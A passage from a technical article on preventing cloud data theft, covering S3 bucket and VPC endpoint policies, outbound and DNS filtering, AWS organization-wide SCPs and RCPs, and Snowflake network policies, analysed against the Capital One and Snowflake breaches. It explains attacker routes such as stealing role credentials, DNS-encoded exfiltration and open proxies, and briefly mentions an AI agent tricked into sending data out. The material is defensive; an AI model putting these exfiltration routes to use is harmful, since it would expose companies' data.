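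Upkeep is the larger problem for a big company. Capital One had more than 700 buckets, and each would have needed its own copy of the policy. A new VPC or office could have meant 700 edits, and one missed bucket would have stayed open. A reader of AWS's help page asks how to do this for thousands of buckets and address ranges around the world without listing every bucket. The page itself suggests an SCP for the buckets in an account, which moves the rule from the bucket to the organization.

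Newer conditions reduce some of this work. `aws:VpceOrgID` lets the owner accept any endpoint in the company's organization, so adding an endpoint doesn't require a policy edit. AWS advises using it only with services that support it. With other services the value is missing, and a negated condition would then refuse legitimate requests. AWS (2025) also introduced `aws:SourceVpcArn`, which gives the VPC's full name and lets the owner accept requests only through endpoints in particular regions.

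### Testing the policy against the logs

An owner can find most of these problems before anyone loses access by applying the policy's four tests to past requests in CloudTrail's logs, which record the role that made each request and where it came from. The new policy would have blocked any successful request for which all four tests are true.

AWS points to Data perimeter helper, a tool that analyses CloudTrail logs to show what a planned rule would affect. The owner then has to explain each request the rule would block. Some will come from a partner or a forgotten server, and the owner can add the network to the policy or change the route. When only requests that should be blocked remain, the owner can apply the policy to one bucket, watch for errors and then apply it to the others.

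The test depends on complete logs. CloudTrail does not record reads of individual files unless the owner turns this on. A month of logs can also miss a report that runs once a quarter, so the owner of an important bucket should use a longer period.

In Capital One's case, such a test might have exposed the theft. Anyone who ran the policy against the bank's logs for March 2019 would have seen WAF-Role reading credit card applications from an address that public records assign to a VPN company. The bank could have learned of the theft in April instead of July. But the owner has to investigate unfamiliar addresses, because adding every address in the logs to the list to avoid breaking anything would have allowed requests from IPredator's customers too.

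## VPC endpoint policies and filters on outbound traffic

A bucket policy that accepts only known networks does little against an intruder who controls a server on one of those networks. VPC endpoint policies can limit which S3 buckets that intruder sends the files to, and outbound filters can limit where the server's other internet connections go.

### Keeping servers to the company's own buckets

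According to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*, each endpoint has one policy, and an owner can replace the permissive default with a narrower one. This example follows an AWS sample and is for an imaginary bank whose organization ID is o-examplebank.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Sid": "AllowOnlyOurIdentitiesAndOurBuckets",
    "Effect": "Allow",
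    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-examplebank",
        "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-examplebank"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The policy allows a request only if the caller's account (`aws:PrincipalOrgID`) and the bucket (`aws:ResourceOrgID`) both belong to the bank's organization. Many personal AWS accounts belong to no organization, so requests involving them lack at least one of these values and the policy doesn't allow them either.

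Unlike the bucket policy, the endpoint policy doesn't need an explicit deny, because a role's own permissions can't replace an allow missing from the endpoint policy. AWS re:Post's *Restricting AWS service access with VPC endpoint policies* notes that an allow-based policy implicitly denies anything it leaves out.

Small changes can break the policy, and some of Amazon's own samples need care:

- AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide to egress controls from June 2026, prints an endpoint policy that contains only a denial, for buckets outside the organization. On its own it allows nothing, so every S3 request through the endpoint would fail. It needs an allow statement beside it.
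- An owner might require only that the bucket's organization match the caller's, to avoid writing out the identifier. AWS warns against this. An intruder who uses keys from their own organization to reach their own bucket would pass the test.
- The replacement that AWS suggests compares both values with the company's identifier in a single "not equals" condition. In a deny statement this is too weak, because the denial applies only if both values differ. A company role that writes to an outsider's bucket would escape it.

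A strict policy also blocks some legitimate requests. Servers may need drivers from buckets that Amazon owns, or data from a partner's bucket, and each of these needs an exception. AWS recommends that an exception for a partner name the partner's account as well as the bucket. Otherwise, if the partner deleted the bucket, a stranger could create one with the same name and the exception would cover it.

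### Filters for other outbound traffic

Servers can also connect to websites, file-sharing services and rented machines. In the layout that AWS describes, the company's VPCs send all internet-bound traffic through a central hub to a firewall, which allows connections only to approved destinations.

The simplest filter is an allowlist of domains, such as those of a payment processor and a software update site. The firewall drops connections to anything else. Most programs encrypt their connections but usually send the site's name unencrypted at the start, so the firewall can check it without decrypting the rest. An intruder can exploit this by sending an approved name while connecting to a different address.

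A proxy closes that gap because the company's server gives it only the site's name, and the proxy looks up the address and makes the connection itself. AWS has such a proxy in preview. It can also filter by URL path and request type, for example to permit downloads from a site but not uploads.

DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into numeric addresses, needs its own filter because servers in a VPC normally send these look-ups to Amazon's resolver without passing through the firewall. An intruder can encode data in a long made-up name under a domain they own and look up that name. The resolver then passes the name to the intruder's name server, which records the data. A DNS filter blocks look-ups of unapproved domains. This method of theft suits small secrets much better than bulk data. If each name holds 150 bytes, a set of role credentials takes about ten look-ups, but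 100 gigabytes takes nearly 700 million, or about eight days at 1,000 a second.

A volume limit caps how much a server may send in a given time, or raises an alarm above some amount. The AWS guide doesn't include one. The AWS firewall can handle up to 100 gigabits a second in each availability zone (a group of Amazon data centres), enough to pass 100 gigabytes in eight seconds. A company can set its own alarm by adding up the bytes in the firewall's logs. Such an alarm is most useful for very large data, such as model weights.

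### The Capital One theft, step by step

Suppose Capital One had run all these controls in March 2019 but had no network condition on its buckets.

1. Thompson connected from outside to the bank's firewall server and sent it a command. This was inbound traffic, and the server's job was to receive requests from outside.
2. The server most likely fetched the role credentials from its metadata service at 169.254.169.254. That address works only from the server itself, so the request did not go through an endpoint or an outbound filter. It also needed no DNS look-up, because the address was already a number.
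3. The credentials went back to Thompson in the reply. A domain allowlist checks connections that the company's servers open, and Thompson had opened this one.
4. She sent the list and sync commands from Tor and IPredator to S3's public address. These requests did not pass through the bank's VPC, so no endpoint policy applied to them.
5. S3 returned the files to the address that had asked for them. The bank's outbound filters were not on that route.

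A volume limit would have counted a few lines of text in step 3 and nothing in step 5.

A filter that read the server's replies to website visitors might have recognized a secret key in step 3, but an ordinary outbound allowlist does not inspect those replies. Amazon's later fix works at step 2. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the new metadata service gives credentials only to a program that has first obtained a token with a PUT request, which ordinary web browsing rarely uses. Amazon found that the vast majority of misconfigured web application firewalls do not forward PUT requests.

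In a different account of the theft, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Thompson copied the files from the server itself. Its author simulated the attack on the assumption that she had command-line access to the server. The outside addresses in Capital One's logs make this account less likely. If it is right, the endpoint policy would still have allowed the reads, because the role and the buckets both belonged to the bank. The allowlist would have blocked the server from opening a connection to Thompson's home, but it would not have stopped her from fetching the files through the hole in the firewall, as replies to her own requests.

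Outbound filters would probably have worked better against Thompson's cryptocurrency mining. Mining programs usually connect to an outside server to collect work and return results, and an allowlist would have blocked those connections. The blocked attempts could also have alerted the victims that an intruder was running programs on their servers.

### Data in Snowflake's accounts

The Snowflake customers' networks were even less involved, because the thieves downloaded the files from Snowflake's own storage. Strict endpoint policies and firewalls on every VPC a customer owned would not have affected the theft. Snowflake could have filtered traffic leaving its storage, but customers could only restrict who connected to their accounts.

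An outbound filter might have helped earlier, when the malware sent saved passwords from infected computers to its operators. An allowlist on an office network could have blocked that connection. But a customer's office firewall does not cover a contractor's home computer, and a filter installed in 2024 would have been too late for passwords stolen years earlier.

### Copying to a bucket of one's own

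Endpoint policies are much more useful against someone who is already on a server inside the VPC, which is a realistic threat. According to AWS, in December 2025 organized groups began trying to exploit a flaw in React, a widely used web programming tool, within hours of its announcement. The flaw could let attackers run commands on other people's servers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) adds that malicious insiders increasingly take data through cloud storage they personally control.

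Suppose an intruder can run commands on one of the imaginary bank's servers, and the server's role can read the card-applications bucket. The intruder also has a personal AWS account, outside any organization, with a bucket called spare-copy in the same region.

| Request from the server | Caller's organization | Bucket's organization | Endpoint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read card-applications with the server's role | The bank | The bank | Allows |
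| Upload to spare-copy with the intruder's own keys | None | None | Refuses |
| Upload to spare-copy with the server's role | The bank | None | Refuses |

Without the example policy, the third request would succeed if the role had broad permission to write to S3 and the intruder had configured the spare-copy bucket to accept it. A policy that checked only the caller's organization would allow the request, so the example also checks the bucket's organization.

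The intruder could also have S3 copy the file directly from one bucket to the other. The file would then never reach the server, so a volume limit would count only the short copy command. But that command goes through the endpoint and names spare-copy as the destination, so the endpoint policy still blocks it.

The firewall can't replace the endpoint policy here. A gateway endpoint adds its own route for S3, which takes priority over the general route to the firewall, so these uploads bypass the firewall. With the default policy, a new endpoint can make a well-filtered network less secure. Removing the endpoint doesn't solve the problem, because the servers need S3. The firewall would have to allow S3's domain, and a domain name doesn't reliably show who owns a bucket.

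The refusals are also useful as evidence. A server that suddenly tries to upload files with outside credentials deserves immediate attention. In February 2025, according to AWS, CloudTrail gained a built-in way to log requests that an endpoint policy denies and to detect outside credentials at an endpoint. AWS's *Logging network activity events* states that refused requests carry the error code VpceAccessDenied and that this logging is off by default.

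An intruder whose request is refused can try other routes. A gateway endpoint covers only its own region, so a request to a bucket in another region goes through the firewall instead, which should block S3 in regions the company doesn't use. The allowlist blocks file-sharing sites, and the DNS filter blocks data hidden in DNS look-ups. The intruder's easiest option may be to display the role's credentials on screen, copy them to a laptop and download the files from S3's public address, as Thompson did.

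### Why the endpoint needs a bucket rule

AWS's *Controlling access from VPC endpoints with bucket policies* states that VPC endpoints change only how requests are routed, and that S3's public addresses continue to work.

The endpoint supplies the VPC identifier that a bucket policy checks, so a policy that accepts only requests from the company's VPC also blocks the company's own servers if they don't connect through an endpoint. The endpoint alone is not enough, because S3 accepts the stolen credentials from anywhere unless the bucket has such a policy.

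The next table assumes that the VPC has an endpoint. It compares a download like Thompson's with the intruder's copy to spare-copy.

| Bucket rule | Endpoint policy | Download from outside with stolen role credentials | Copy from a company server to spare-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Default | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| None | Company buckets only | Succeeds | Fails, but the intruder can use the keys outside |
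| Company VPC only | Default | Fails | Succeeds |
| Company VPC only | Company buckets only | Fails | Fails |

Even with both controls, files can leave as replies to a connection opened from outside. AWS warns about open proxies, misconfigured servers that forward traffic for anyone on the internet. If a company server in the VPC were an open proxy, a thief with role credentials could send S3 requests through it and satisfy both the bucket rule and the endpoint policy. The files would return over the thief's own connection, so the server would not need to open one to an unapproved site. A volume limit could catch this only if it also counted replies to inbound connections.

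### Amazon's 2026 guidance and the two thefts

The AWS guide supports its argument with two scenarios, an intruder on a server and an AI agent that an attacker has tricked into sending data out. Both involve unauthorized outbound traffic, as the guide says, but that description doesn't fit the Capital One or Snowflake thefts, because most of the data never crossed the victim's network.

The thefts support the guide's distinction between network paths, which firewalls and DNS filters protect, and requests to Amazon's services, which need a data perimeter. Thompson's sync commands were ordinary requests to S3, and no firewall on the bank's network could have stopped them.

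The guide also claims that a data perimeter helps prevent someone with valid credentials from using Amazon's services to move data to resources outside the organization. This is true of copying data to spare-copy, but Thompson's home server was not an Amazon resource, so only the perimeter's network rules would have stopped her.

AWS suggests introducing DNS filtering in the first phase, because it is quick to set up, and the data perimeter in the second. A company worried about a theft like Capital One's should reverse that order, because a data perimeter with a network condition would have blocked the downloads, and DNS filtering would not have affected any recorded step of the theft.

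## Organization-wide policies on identities and resources

Amazon's service control policies (SCPs) and resource control policies (RCPs) let a company write a network rule once for all its accounts instead of copying it to every bucket.

### Ceilings for every account

A large company often has a separate AWS account for each team or product. AWS Organizations is a service that arranges these accounts in a tree. The top of the tree is called the root, which is unrelated to an account's root user. Organizational units sit below the root and hold accounts the way folders hold files. An administrator can attach an SCP or RCP at any point in the tree, and it applies to every account below that point. One account, the management account, runs the organization, and the rest are member accounts.

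SCPs and RCPs limit permissions but never grant any. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, users in a member account can't perform an action that an SCP denies, even if the account's administrator gives them full permissions. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* describes the same kind of limit on what anyone can do with a resource. Both kinds of policy are harder to remove than a bucket policy. A thief with an administrator's credentials for one member account could delete the bucket policies there, but would normally need access to the management account to remove an SCP or RCP.

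An SCP follows the company's identities wherever they send requests, while an RCP stays with the company's resources, whoever sends the request.

| Request | Does the bank's SCP apply? | Does the bank's RCP apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's role reads the bank's bucket | Yes | Yes |
| The bank's role reads a supplier's bucket | Yes | No |
| A supplier's role reads the bank's bucket | No | Yes |
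| An anonymous caller reads the bank's bucket | No | Yes |

Both kinds of policy have exemptions:

- SCPs don't affect users and roles in the management account, and RCPs don't affect resources there. A company should therefore keep very little in that account.
- Neither affects service-linked roles, which Amazon's services use to work in a customer's account.
- SCPs don't limit a few minor tasks, such as signing up for Amazon's Enterprise support plan as the root user.
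- RCPs don't cover encryption keys that Amazon manages for the customer. A company that wants an organization-wide network rule on its keys has to manage the keys itself.

### An SCP for the company's roles

This SCP refuses S3 requests by an imaginary bank's users and roles unless they come from the bank's VPC or offices.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "RefuseOurIdentitiesOnUnknownNetworks",
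    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d"},
      "NotIpAddress": {"aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24"},
      "BoolIfExists": {"aws:ViaAWSService": "false"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The conditions work as they do in a bucket policy. The policy has no "Principal" line because an SCP applies to every user and role in the accounts below it. Suppose Capital One had attached this policy, with its own networks filled in, before Thompson's attack.

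1. Thompson found the faulty firewall and got WAF-Role's credentials from the server. Neither step involved a request to S3, so the SCP had no effect.
2. She sent requests from Tor to list the bank's buckets. They had no VPC identifier and came from unknown addresses, so Amazon would have refused them.
3. She sent sync commands from IPredator. Amazon would have refused these for the same reason.
4. On 21 April she listed the buckets again from IPredator, and this request would have failed too.

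Unlike a bucket policy, the SCP can block the request to list all buckets. The SCP applies to WAF-Role itself, so it works even though the request names no particular bucket. Thompson would have had working credentials but no list of the 700 bucket names.

The SCP has the same two gaps as the bucket policy. Thompson might have got around it by sending her requests through the firewall server, and its exception for Amazon's services still lets a thief use Athena from outside if the stolen role has permission.

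The example covers only S3. A bank could extend it to other services, but its servers would then also have to reach each one from a listed network.

### An RCP for the company's buckets

The next policy is close to a sample in AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks*. The bank attaches it once, and it covers every bucket in the member accounts, including buckets that employees create later.

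```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "RefuseUnknownNetworksOnAllBuckets",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
        "aws:VpceOrgID": "o-examplebank",
        "aws:PrincipalTag/network-perimeter-exception": "true"
      },
      "NotIpAddressIfExists": {"aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24"},
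      "BoolIfExists": {
        "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false",
        "aws:ViaAWSService": "false"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`aws:VpceOrgID` accepts any endpoint in the bank's organization. The tag is a label that an administrator can put on a role to exempt it.

Thompson's sync commands would have failed because they did not come through an endpoint, they came from an address outside the bank's range, and WAF-Role presumably would not have had the tag. The firewall server could still have read the files through one of the bank's endpoints.

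The bucket listing would probably have succeeded, leaving Thompson with a list of 700 buckets but unable to open any of them. AWS explains that RCPs apply to the resources a request has to be authorized for, such as the file in a download. The permission to list all buckets doesn't concern any one bucket. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum (*ABAC for list or read resources*), confirms that bucket policies don't affect this permission, and the same reasoning should hold for RCPs.

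An RCP is the better choice against a thief who steals a supplier's credentials. The bank's SCP doesn't apply to the supplier's role, because the role isn't the bank's. If a bucket policy lets that role read a file, the RCP would still refuse the thief's request unless it came from an expected network.

A policy based on `aws:VpceOrgID` is convenient, but it accepts requests from any endpoint in the organization, so a thief who controls a forgotten test server could use stolen production credentials from there. To reduce this risk, AWS offers two narrower condition keys. `aws:VpceOrgPaths` limits requests to endpoints in one organizational unit, and `aws:VpceAccount` limits them to endpoints in one account. A bank could use `aws:VpceOrgPaths` to keep test servers away from its production buckets.

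### Credentials tied to one server

Amazon customers can also tie role credentials to the server that received them. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* (2023) describes two pairs of values for doing this on EC2, Amazon's server rental service.

| | Value from the credentials | Value from the request |
|---|---|---|
| VPC | `aws:EC2InstanceSourceVPC`, the VPC of the server that received them | `aws:SourceVpc`, the VPC of the endpoint that the request came through |
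| Private address | `aws:EC2InstanceSourcePrivateIPv4`, that server's main private address | `aws:VpcSourceIp`, the private address that sent the request to the endpoint |

An SCP can refuse any request in which either pair doesn't match. This condition compares the VPCs:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:EC2InstanceSourceVPC": "${aws:SourceVpc}"
  },
  "Null": {"ec2:SourceInstanceARN": "false"},
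  "BoolIfExists": {"aws:ViaAWSService": "false"}
}
```

Amazon's software replaces `${aws:SourceVpc}` with the VPC identifier from the request. The "Null" test limits the denial to credentials that Amazon issued to a server, so it doesn't affect employees or programs on Lambda. A separate deny statement compares the private addresses.

The policy doesn't list networks, so one copy works for every server in the organization. The table shows where WAF-Role's credentials would have worked.

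| Source of the request | VPC matches | Private address matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor or IPredator, for the bucket listings and sync commands | No | No | Refused |
| A server in the thief's own Amazon account | No | Possibly | Refused |
| Another of the bank's servers in the same VPC | Yes | No | Refused |
| The firewall server | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The second row shows why AWS warns against using the address test alone. Different networks can use the same private addresses, so a thief could give a rented server the same address as the bank's.

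The third row improves on the ordinary network rules. If another server in the VPC were an open proxy, a thief could satisfy a bucket policy by sending requests through it. Those requests would fail the address test, because they would reach the endpoint from the proxy's address instead of the firewall server's. However, Thompson got into Capital One through the firewall server itself, so she might still have been able to send requests that passed both tests.

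AWS notes that the policy blocks any request made with a server's credentials unless the request goes through a VPC endpoint. The company therefore needs endpoints for all the services its servers use, or an exception for each service that lacks one.

Amazon's sample policy at first lacked an exception that servers need to connect to their encrypted disks. AWS added it on 5 April 2023, a month after publication. Security Boulevard's *A new incentive for using AWS VPC endpoints* (2023) gives a version without the exception, so copying it could stop servers from using their encrypted disks.

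### What existed in 2019, and what came later

Capital One could not have used most of these policies before the theft. On 25 March 2019, three days after Thompson copied the files, AWS announced that SCPs could contain conditions (AWS, 2019). Before then, an SCP could ban an action from every network but not from unknown networks alone. AWS's *How to use service control policies to set permission guardrails across accounts* describes conditions as new at that time and allows them only in denials, which is enough for a network rule.

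| Date | New control | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2015 | Bucket policies that test the VPC or endpoint | Almost four years before the Capital One theft |
| 25 March 2019 | SCPs with conditions | Three days after the main copying, and 27 days before the April listing |
| 6 March 2023 | Values that tie credentials to a server | About a year before the Snowflake thefts began |
| 13 November 2024 | RCPs, including for S3 | Just after the Snowflake thefts |
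| 29 August 2025 | `aws:VpceOrgID` and the two narrower values | After both thefts |
| 16 June 2026 | Network rules for console sign-in | After both thefts |

Capital One could in theory have written an SCP after 25 March in time to block the listing on 21 April. But it would have had less than four weeks to test a new feature on all its accounts, and the files had already been stolen.

Capital One had a simpler option before the theft. AWS's *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023) describes the older method, in which a company wrote the permitted VPC or IP addresses into a role's own policy. This restriction on WAF-Role would have blocked both the listing and the sync commands. But Capital One would have needed to add it to every role that could read sensitive data, and AWS acknowledges that the method could require many different policies.

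A company that lost data from S3 in 2024 the way Capital One did would have had fewer excuses, because since March 2023 it could have used one service control policy to tie its role credentials to the servers they were issued to. AWS (2024) launched resource control policies for S3 and four other services in November 2024. In August 2025, AWS (2025) announced condition keys that recognize every VPC endpoint in an organization, so companies no longer had to keep a list of VPCs.

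Since September 2025, SCPs have supported conditions in statements that allow actions, according to AWS (2025). The network rules here don't need this feature because they only deny actions.

### Services, partners and exceptions

RCPs don't cover every place where a company keeps data. AWS extended them to two more services in June 2025, including one that stores packaged programs (AWS, 2025). It added Cognito, which handles user logins, and CloudWatch Logs in January 2026 (AWS, 2026), and the DynamoDB database service in February (AWS, 2026).

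*AWS RCP Support by Service*, a guide from the cloud security company Native, counted 44 entries on Amazon's list of services that support RCPs in August 2026. The main gaps included Lambda, the RDS database service and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. A company can attach policies directly to some of these services' resources, but not to RDS databases, so those depend on SCPs, firewall rules and their own logins.

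When Amazon extends RCPs to another service, a company's existing policies don't automatically cover it. An RCP that covers `s3:*`, for example, still covers only S3. Control Tower, Amazon's tool for managing many accounts, has some ready-made RCPs, but Native notes that none contains a network rule, so the company has to write and maintain its own network rules.

Partners need exceptions to these policies too, and exempting a supplier's role by name is as risky here as in a bucket policy. If the bank instead adds the supplier's account to the accepted values of `aws:VpceAccount`, the supplier's requests must still come through one of its own endpoints.

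The exception tag carries a similar risk. Credentials for a tagged role work from any network, and anyone who can add the tag can exempt a role from the rule. The bank should limit who can add the tag and regularly check which roles have it.

Native warns that an RCP that refuses everyone outside the organization also blocks CloudTrail from writing its logs to the company's buckets, because CloudTrail's identity belongs to Amazon. Exempting all of Amazon's services solves this, but a stranger could then set up an Amazon service in their own account and direct it at the company's bucket. The `aws:SourceOrgID` condition prevents this by checking whether the service is working for an account in the organization.

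### How much fits in a policy

The limit on the size of an SCP used to be a practical problem for companies with many networks. AWS (2026) doubled it in May 2026, from 5,120 to 10,240 characters, and now lets a company attach ten SCPs at each point in the tree instead of five. RCPs are still limited to 5,120 characters, according to AWS. Classmethod's *AWS Organizations' RCP Quota Has Doubled, So I Checked the 2,000 Limit* (2026) gives the limit at each point as five RCPs, including Amazon's default policy.

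A full VPC identifier with its quotation marks and comma takes about 24 characters, so an RCP has room for just under 200 of them. Splitting a longer list between two RCPs would block every VPC, because each RCP would deny the VPCs on the other's list and a single denial is enough to prevent access. The company could instead attach different lists to different organizational units, or use `aws:VpceOrgID`, which takes the same space regardless of the number of VPCs.

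### When a rule is wrong everywhere

A mistake in a bucket policy affects one bucket, but the same mistake in an RCP at the root can cut off every bucket in the organization's member accounts. For example, if the bank left a VPC out of the policy, all the servers in that VPC could lose access to their files at once.

Every organization starts with an SCP called FullAWSAccess, which leaves all actions permitted. AWS warns that if an administrator removes it without replacing it with another allow policy, every action in the member accounts fails.

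The management account is exempt from SCPs, so an administrator there can undo the damage from a bad one. But turning off SCPs altogether to do this is risky. According to AWS, it detaches every SCP in the organization, and turning them on again restores only FullAWSAccess. The administrator would then have to reattach the good SCPs by hand.

AWS strongly recommends testing before attaching either kind of policy to the root. A careful rollout might go like this:

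1. Run the planned rule against past requests in CloudTrail's logs, as for a bucket policy. Amazon's records of when each account last used a service can also show which services the rule might disrupt.
2. Attach the policy to a test account, or create a test organizational unit and move accounts into it one at a time.
3. Look for "Access Denied" errors and find out whether each refused request was legitimate.
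4. Attach the policy to larger units, and to the root only at the end.

The third step became easier in January 2026. According to the blog haitmg.pl (2026), many error messages now identify the exact policy that denied a request, instead of only its type. This helps when several SCPs apply to an account.

A slow rollout leaves the last accounts exposed to stolen credentials for longer. The company can put bucket policies on its most valuable data in the meantime.

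### Signing in to the console

People also manage Amazon accounts through a website called the console. In June 2026, Amazon extended network rules to console sign-in, through an RCP for the whole organization or a policy on a single account (AWS, 2026). These rules would block a thief who buys an employee's Amazon password and tries it from a VPN, so they would help against a theft like Snowflake's if the stolen passwords were for Amazon accounts.

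AWS's *Controlling console access with resource-based policies and resource control policies* explains that Amazon checks the network both before and after it verifies the user. Amazon refuses a root user on an unknown network before prompting for a password. It checks again whenever the console session requests new credentials, so a thief who copied a session to another network should lose access at that point.

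The policy has to cover three separate actions in the sign-in process, because omitting one leaves that stage unprotected. AWS's sample also checks the region, because VPCs in different regions can have the same identifier, but AWS's 2023 post on server credentials calls these identifiers globally unique. The discrepancy probably matters little, since Amazon assigns the identifiers and a thief can't choose one. A company that wants to be sure can use `aws:SourceVpcArn`, a condition that includes the region.

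The sign-in rules would not have stopped Thompson, because they don't apply to requests that a program signs with access keys, which is how she used S3. They supplement the SCP and RCP above.

The same gap lets an administrator with suitable keys turn off the restriction by command if a bad rule locks everyone out of the console. A thief who stole those keys could do the same, so a company should give this permission to as few roles as possible. AWS also recommends exempting at least one emergency identity, and requiring a second proof of identity if it is a role.

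The organization-wide version needs extra care in testing because it takes effect in all accounts at once. AWS recommends trying it in a separate test organization first. Another AWS feature lets employees use the console from a network with no internet connection, though sign-in through IAM Identity Center, Amazon's single sign-on service, still has to go over the internet.

### Why these policies don't reach Snowflake

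None of these policies would have stopped the Snowflake thefts, even if every customer had used them. An SCP applies to the users and roles in a company's Amazon accounts, but the thieves logged in with Snowflake usernames. An RCP applies to resources in accounts in the company's organization, but the tables and internal stages were in Snowflake's accounts. The new sign-in rules cover Amazon's console, not Snowflake's login page.

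A customer can keep some files in its own S3 bucket and let Snowflake read them through an external stage. The customer's RCP applies to that bucket, but it has to allow Snowflake's requests for the stage to work. A thief who logs in to Snowflake with a stolen password could then read the files through the stage, and the RCP would allow it because the request would come from Snowflake as usual. The customer has to block the thief's login with a rule in Snowflake itself.

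## Snowflake's network policies

Snowflake customers can restrict connections with a network policy, which does for a Snowflake account roughly what a network condition does for an S3 bucket. Customers have to set it up themselves. By default, users can connect from any computer or device, according to Snowflake's *Controlling network traffic with network policies*.

### Rules, policies and activation

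An administrator first creates network rules, each of which groups sources of one type, such as IPv4 addresses (the older form of internet address) or private endpoints. A rule doesn't allow or block anything itself, so the administrator adds it to the allowed or blocked list of a network policy. The policy takes effect when the administrator activates it for the whole account, one user or a security integration, which is a connection that lets an outside program or login service use Snowflake.

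This example allows connections only from an imaginary company's offices.

```
CREATE NETWORK RULE office_addresses
  MODE = INGRESS
  TYPE = IPV4
  VALUE_LIST = ('203.0.113.0/24');

CREATE NETWORK POLICY office_only
  ALLOWED_NETWORK_RULE_LIST = ('office_addresses');

ALTER ACCOUNT SET NETWORK_POLICY = office_only;
```

Snowflake refuses every IPv4 address that is not on the allowed list, so the policy doesn't need a blocked list. A blocked list is useful for exceptions, such as blocking one address inside an allowed range. If an address is on both lists, Snowflake blocks it.

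Snowflake won't activate an account policy that excludes the administrator's own current address, so administrators can't immediately lock themselves out by activating one. Once a policy is active, people who have already logged in from an address it doesn't allow can't run any more queries. A customer who discovered a theft in progress could therefore cut off the thief without first working out which password the thief had used.

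### The 2024 logins against an allowlist

In June 2024, HC3, a cybersecurity centre in the US health department, published the IP addresses that Snowflake was investigating. *Prevention of Unauthorized Access for Snowflake* (2024) lists 45.155.91.99 among them. Suppose a victim had activated the office_only policy, and a thief tried to log in from that address with a stolen username and password.

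Snowflake would have refused the login, even with the correct password, because 45.155.91.99 is outside 203.0.113.0/24. The policy covers both Snowflake's website and SnowSQL, the command-line program, so switching programs would not have helped. Pernet reported that the thieves often used one of the two to get in.

The rest of the theft depended on that login. SpecterOps' *Mapping Snowflake's Access Landscape* (2024) identifies the privileges that most of the commands needed, and Snowflake gives those privileges only to a logged-in user.

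| Step after the login | What the thief needed |
|---|---|
| SHOW TABLES, to find data | Permission to use the part of the database that holds the tables |
| SELECT, to read a table | Permission to read that table |
| CREATE TEMPORARY STAGE | Permission to create stages in that part of the database |
| COPY INTO, to write the table to the stage | Permission to write to the stage, which its creator has automatically |
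| GET, to download the files | The temporary stage, which lasts only as long as the session |

Switching to another VPN or renting another server would not have worked, because a login from any address outside the company's range would have failed. The thief would have needed to log in from the company's own network.

### Mandiant's three factors

According to the National Law Review, Mandiant named three factors that let the thieves succeed: the affected accounts had no multi-factor authentication (MFA), old stolen passwords still worked, and there were no network allowlists.

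Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had credentials that were known to have been exposed earlier.

None of the victims had an allowlist, so no allowlist failed in this campaign. This is weaker evidence that allowlists protected other customers, because its strength depends on how many customers had one. If one customer in 20 had an allowlist and it made no difference, about eight of 165 victims should have had one, and finding none would be surprising. If only one in 1,000 had an allowlist, investigators would probably have found none among the victims even if allowlists were useless. Mandiant's finding doesn't include the share of unaffected customers who had an allowlist.

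The finding also doesn't show how much each of the three factors contributed, since the victims had all of them. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, blamed a "combination of multiple factors" in a statement that Computer Weekly quoted. Pernet wrote that the thieves did not target users with MFA. They may also have skipped accounts that blocked their IP addresses.

The better evidence for an allowlist is that Snowflake checks each connecting address against it. A list of the customer's own networks would not have included any of the VPN services or rented servers described in the published reports.

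### User policies that override the account's policy

In Amazon's system, a denial in any applicable policy blocks a request. Snowflake instead uses only the most specific network policy. A user's policy replaces the account's policy, and a policy on a security integration replaces both.

A loose user policy can therefore undo a strict account policy. Suppose the imaginary company has activated office_only for its account, but a contractor can't connect from home. An administrator gives the contractor a user policy that allows 0.0.0.0/0, which means every IPv4 address. The contractor can now connect from home, but anyone who has the contractor's password can also connect from any address. A safer exception would list only the contractor's VPN address.

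Someone who is not a security administrator can add such an exception, because a role that owns the user and has permission to use the policy can activate it for that user. A company that wants to rely on its account policy should therefore also check regularly for user and integration policies.

Snowflake recommends applying policies to groups of users or to integrations whenever possible, instead of to the whole account. This lets a company fit the rules to each person's job, but any user without a policy can still connect from anywhere. Thieves with many stolen passwords can try them all until they find such a user. The Stack quoted Mandiant as saying it had identified hundreds of exposed Snowflake credentials dating back to 2020. To guard against this kind of theft, a company should start with a strict policy for the whole account and add stricter ones for its most powerful users.

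Snowflake can also suspend the policy for a user for a set number of minutes. Only Snowflake can turn on this bypass, so a thief would have to deceive its support staff.

### Private endpoints and public traffic

Some companies connect to Snowflake through a private endpoint in their own cloud network. An administrator can put the endpoint's identifier on the allowed list, but Snowflake warns that this has no effect on requests from the public internet. If that is the policy's only rule, a thief with a stolen password can still log in through the public address.

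An S3 bucket policy that denies requests from outside the company's VPC also blocks public requests. Snowflake does not apply an endpoint rule to public requests, so someone used to S3 could easily and wrongly assume that the rule blocks them.

The administrator has to add a second rule that blocks public addresses:

```
CREATE NETWORK RULE allow_our_endpoint
  MODE = INGRESS
  TYPE = AWSVPCEID
  VALUE_LIST = ('vpce-0a1b2c3d');

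CREATE NETWORK RULE block_public
  MODE = INGRESS
  TYPE = IPV4
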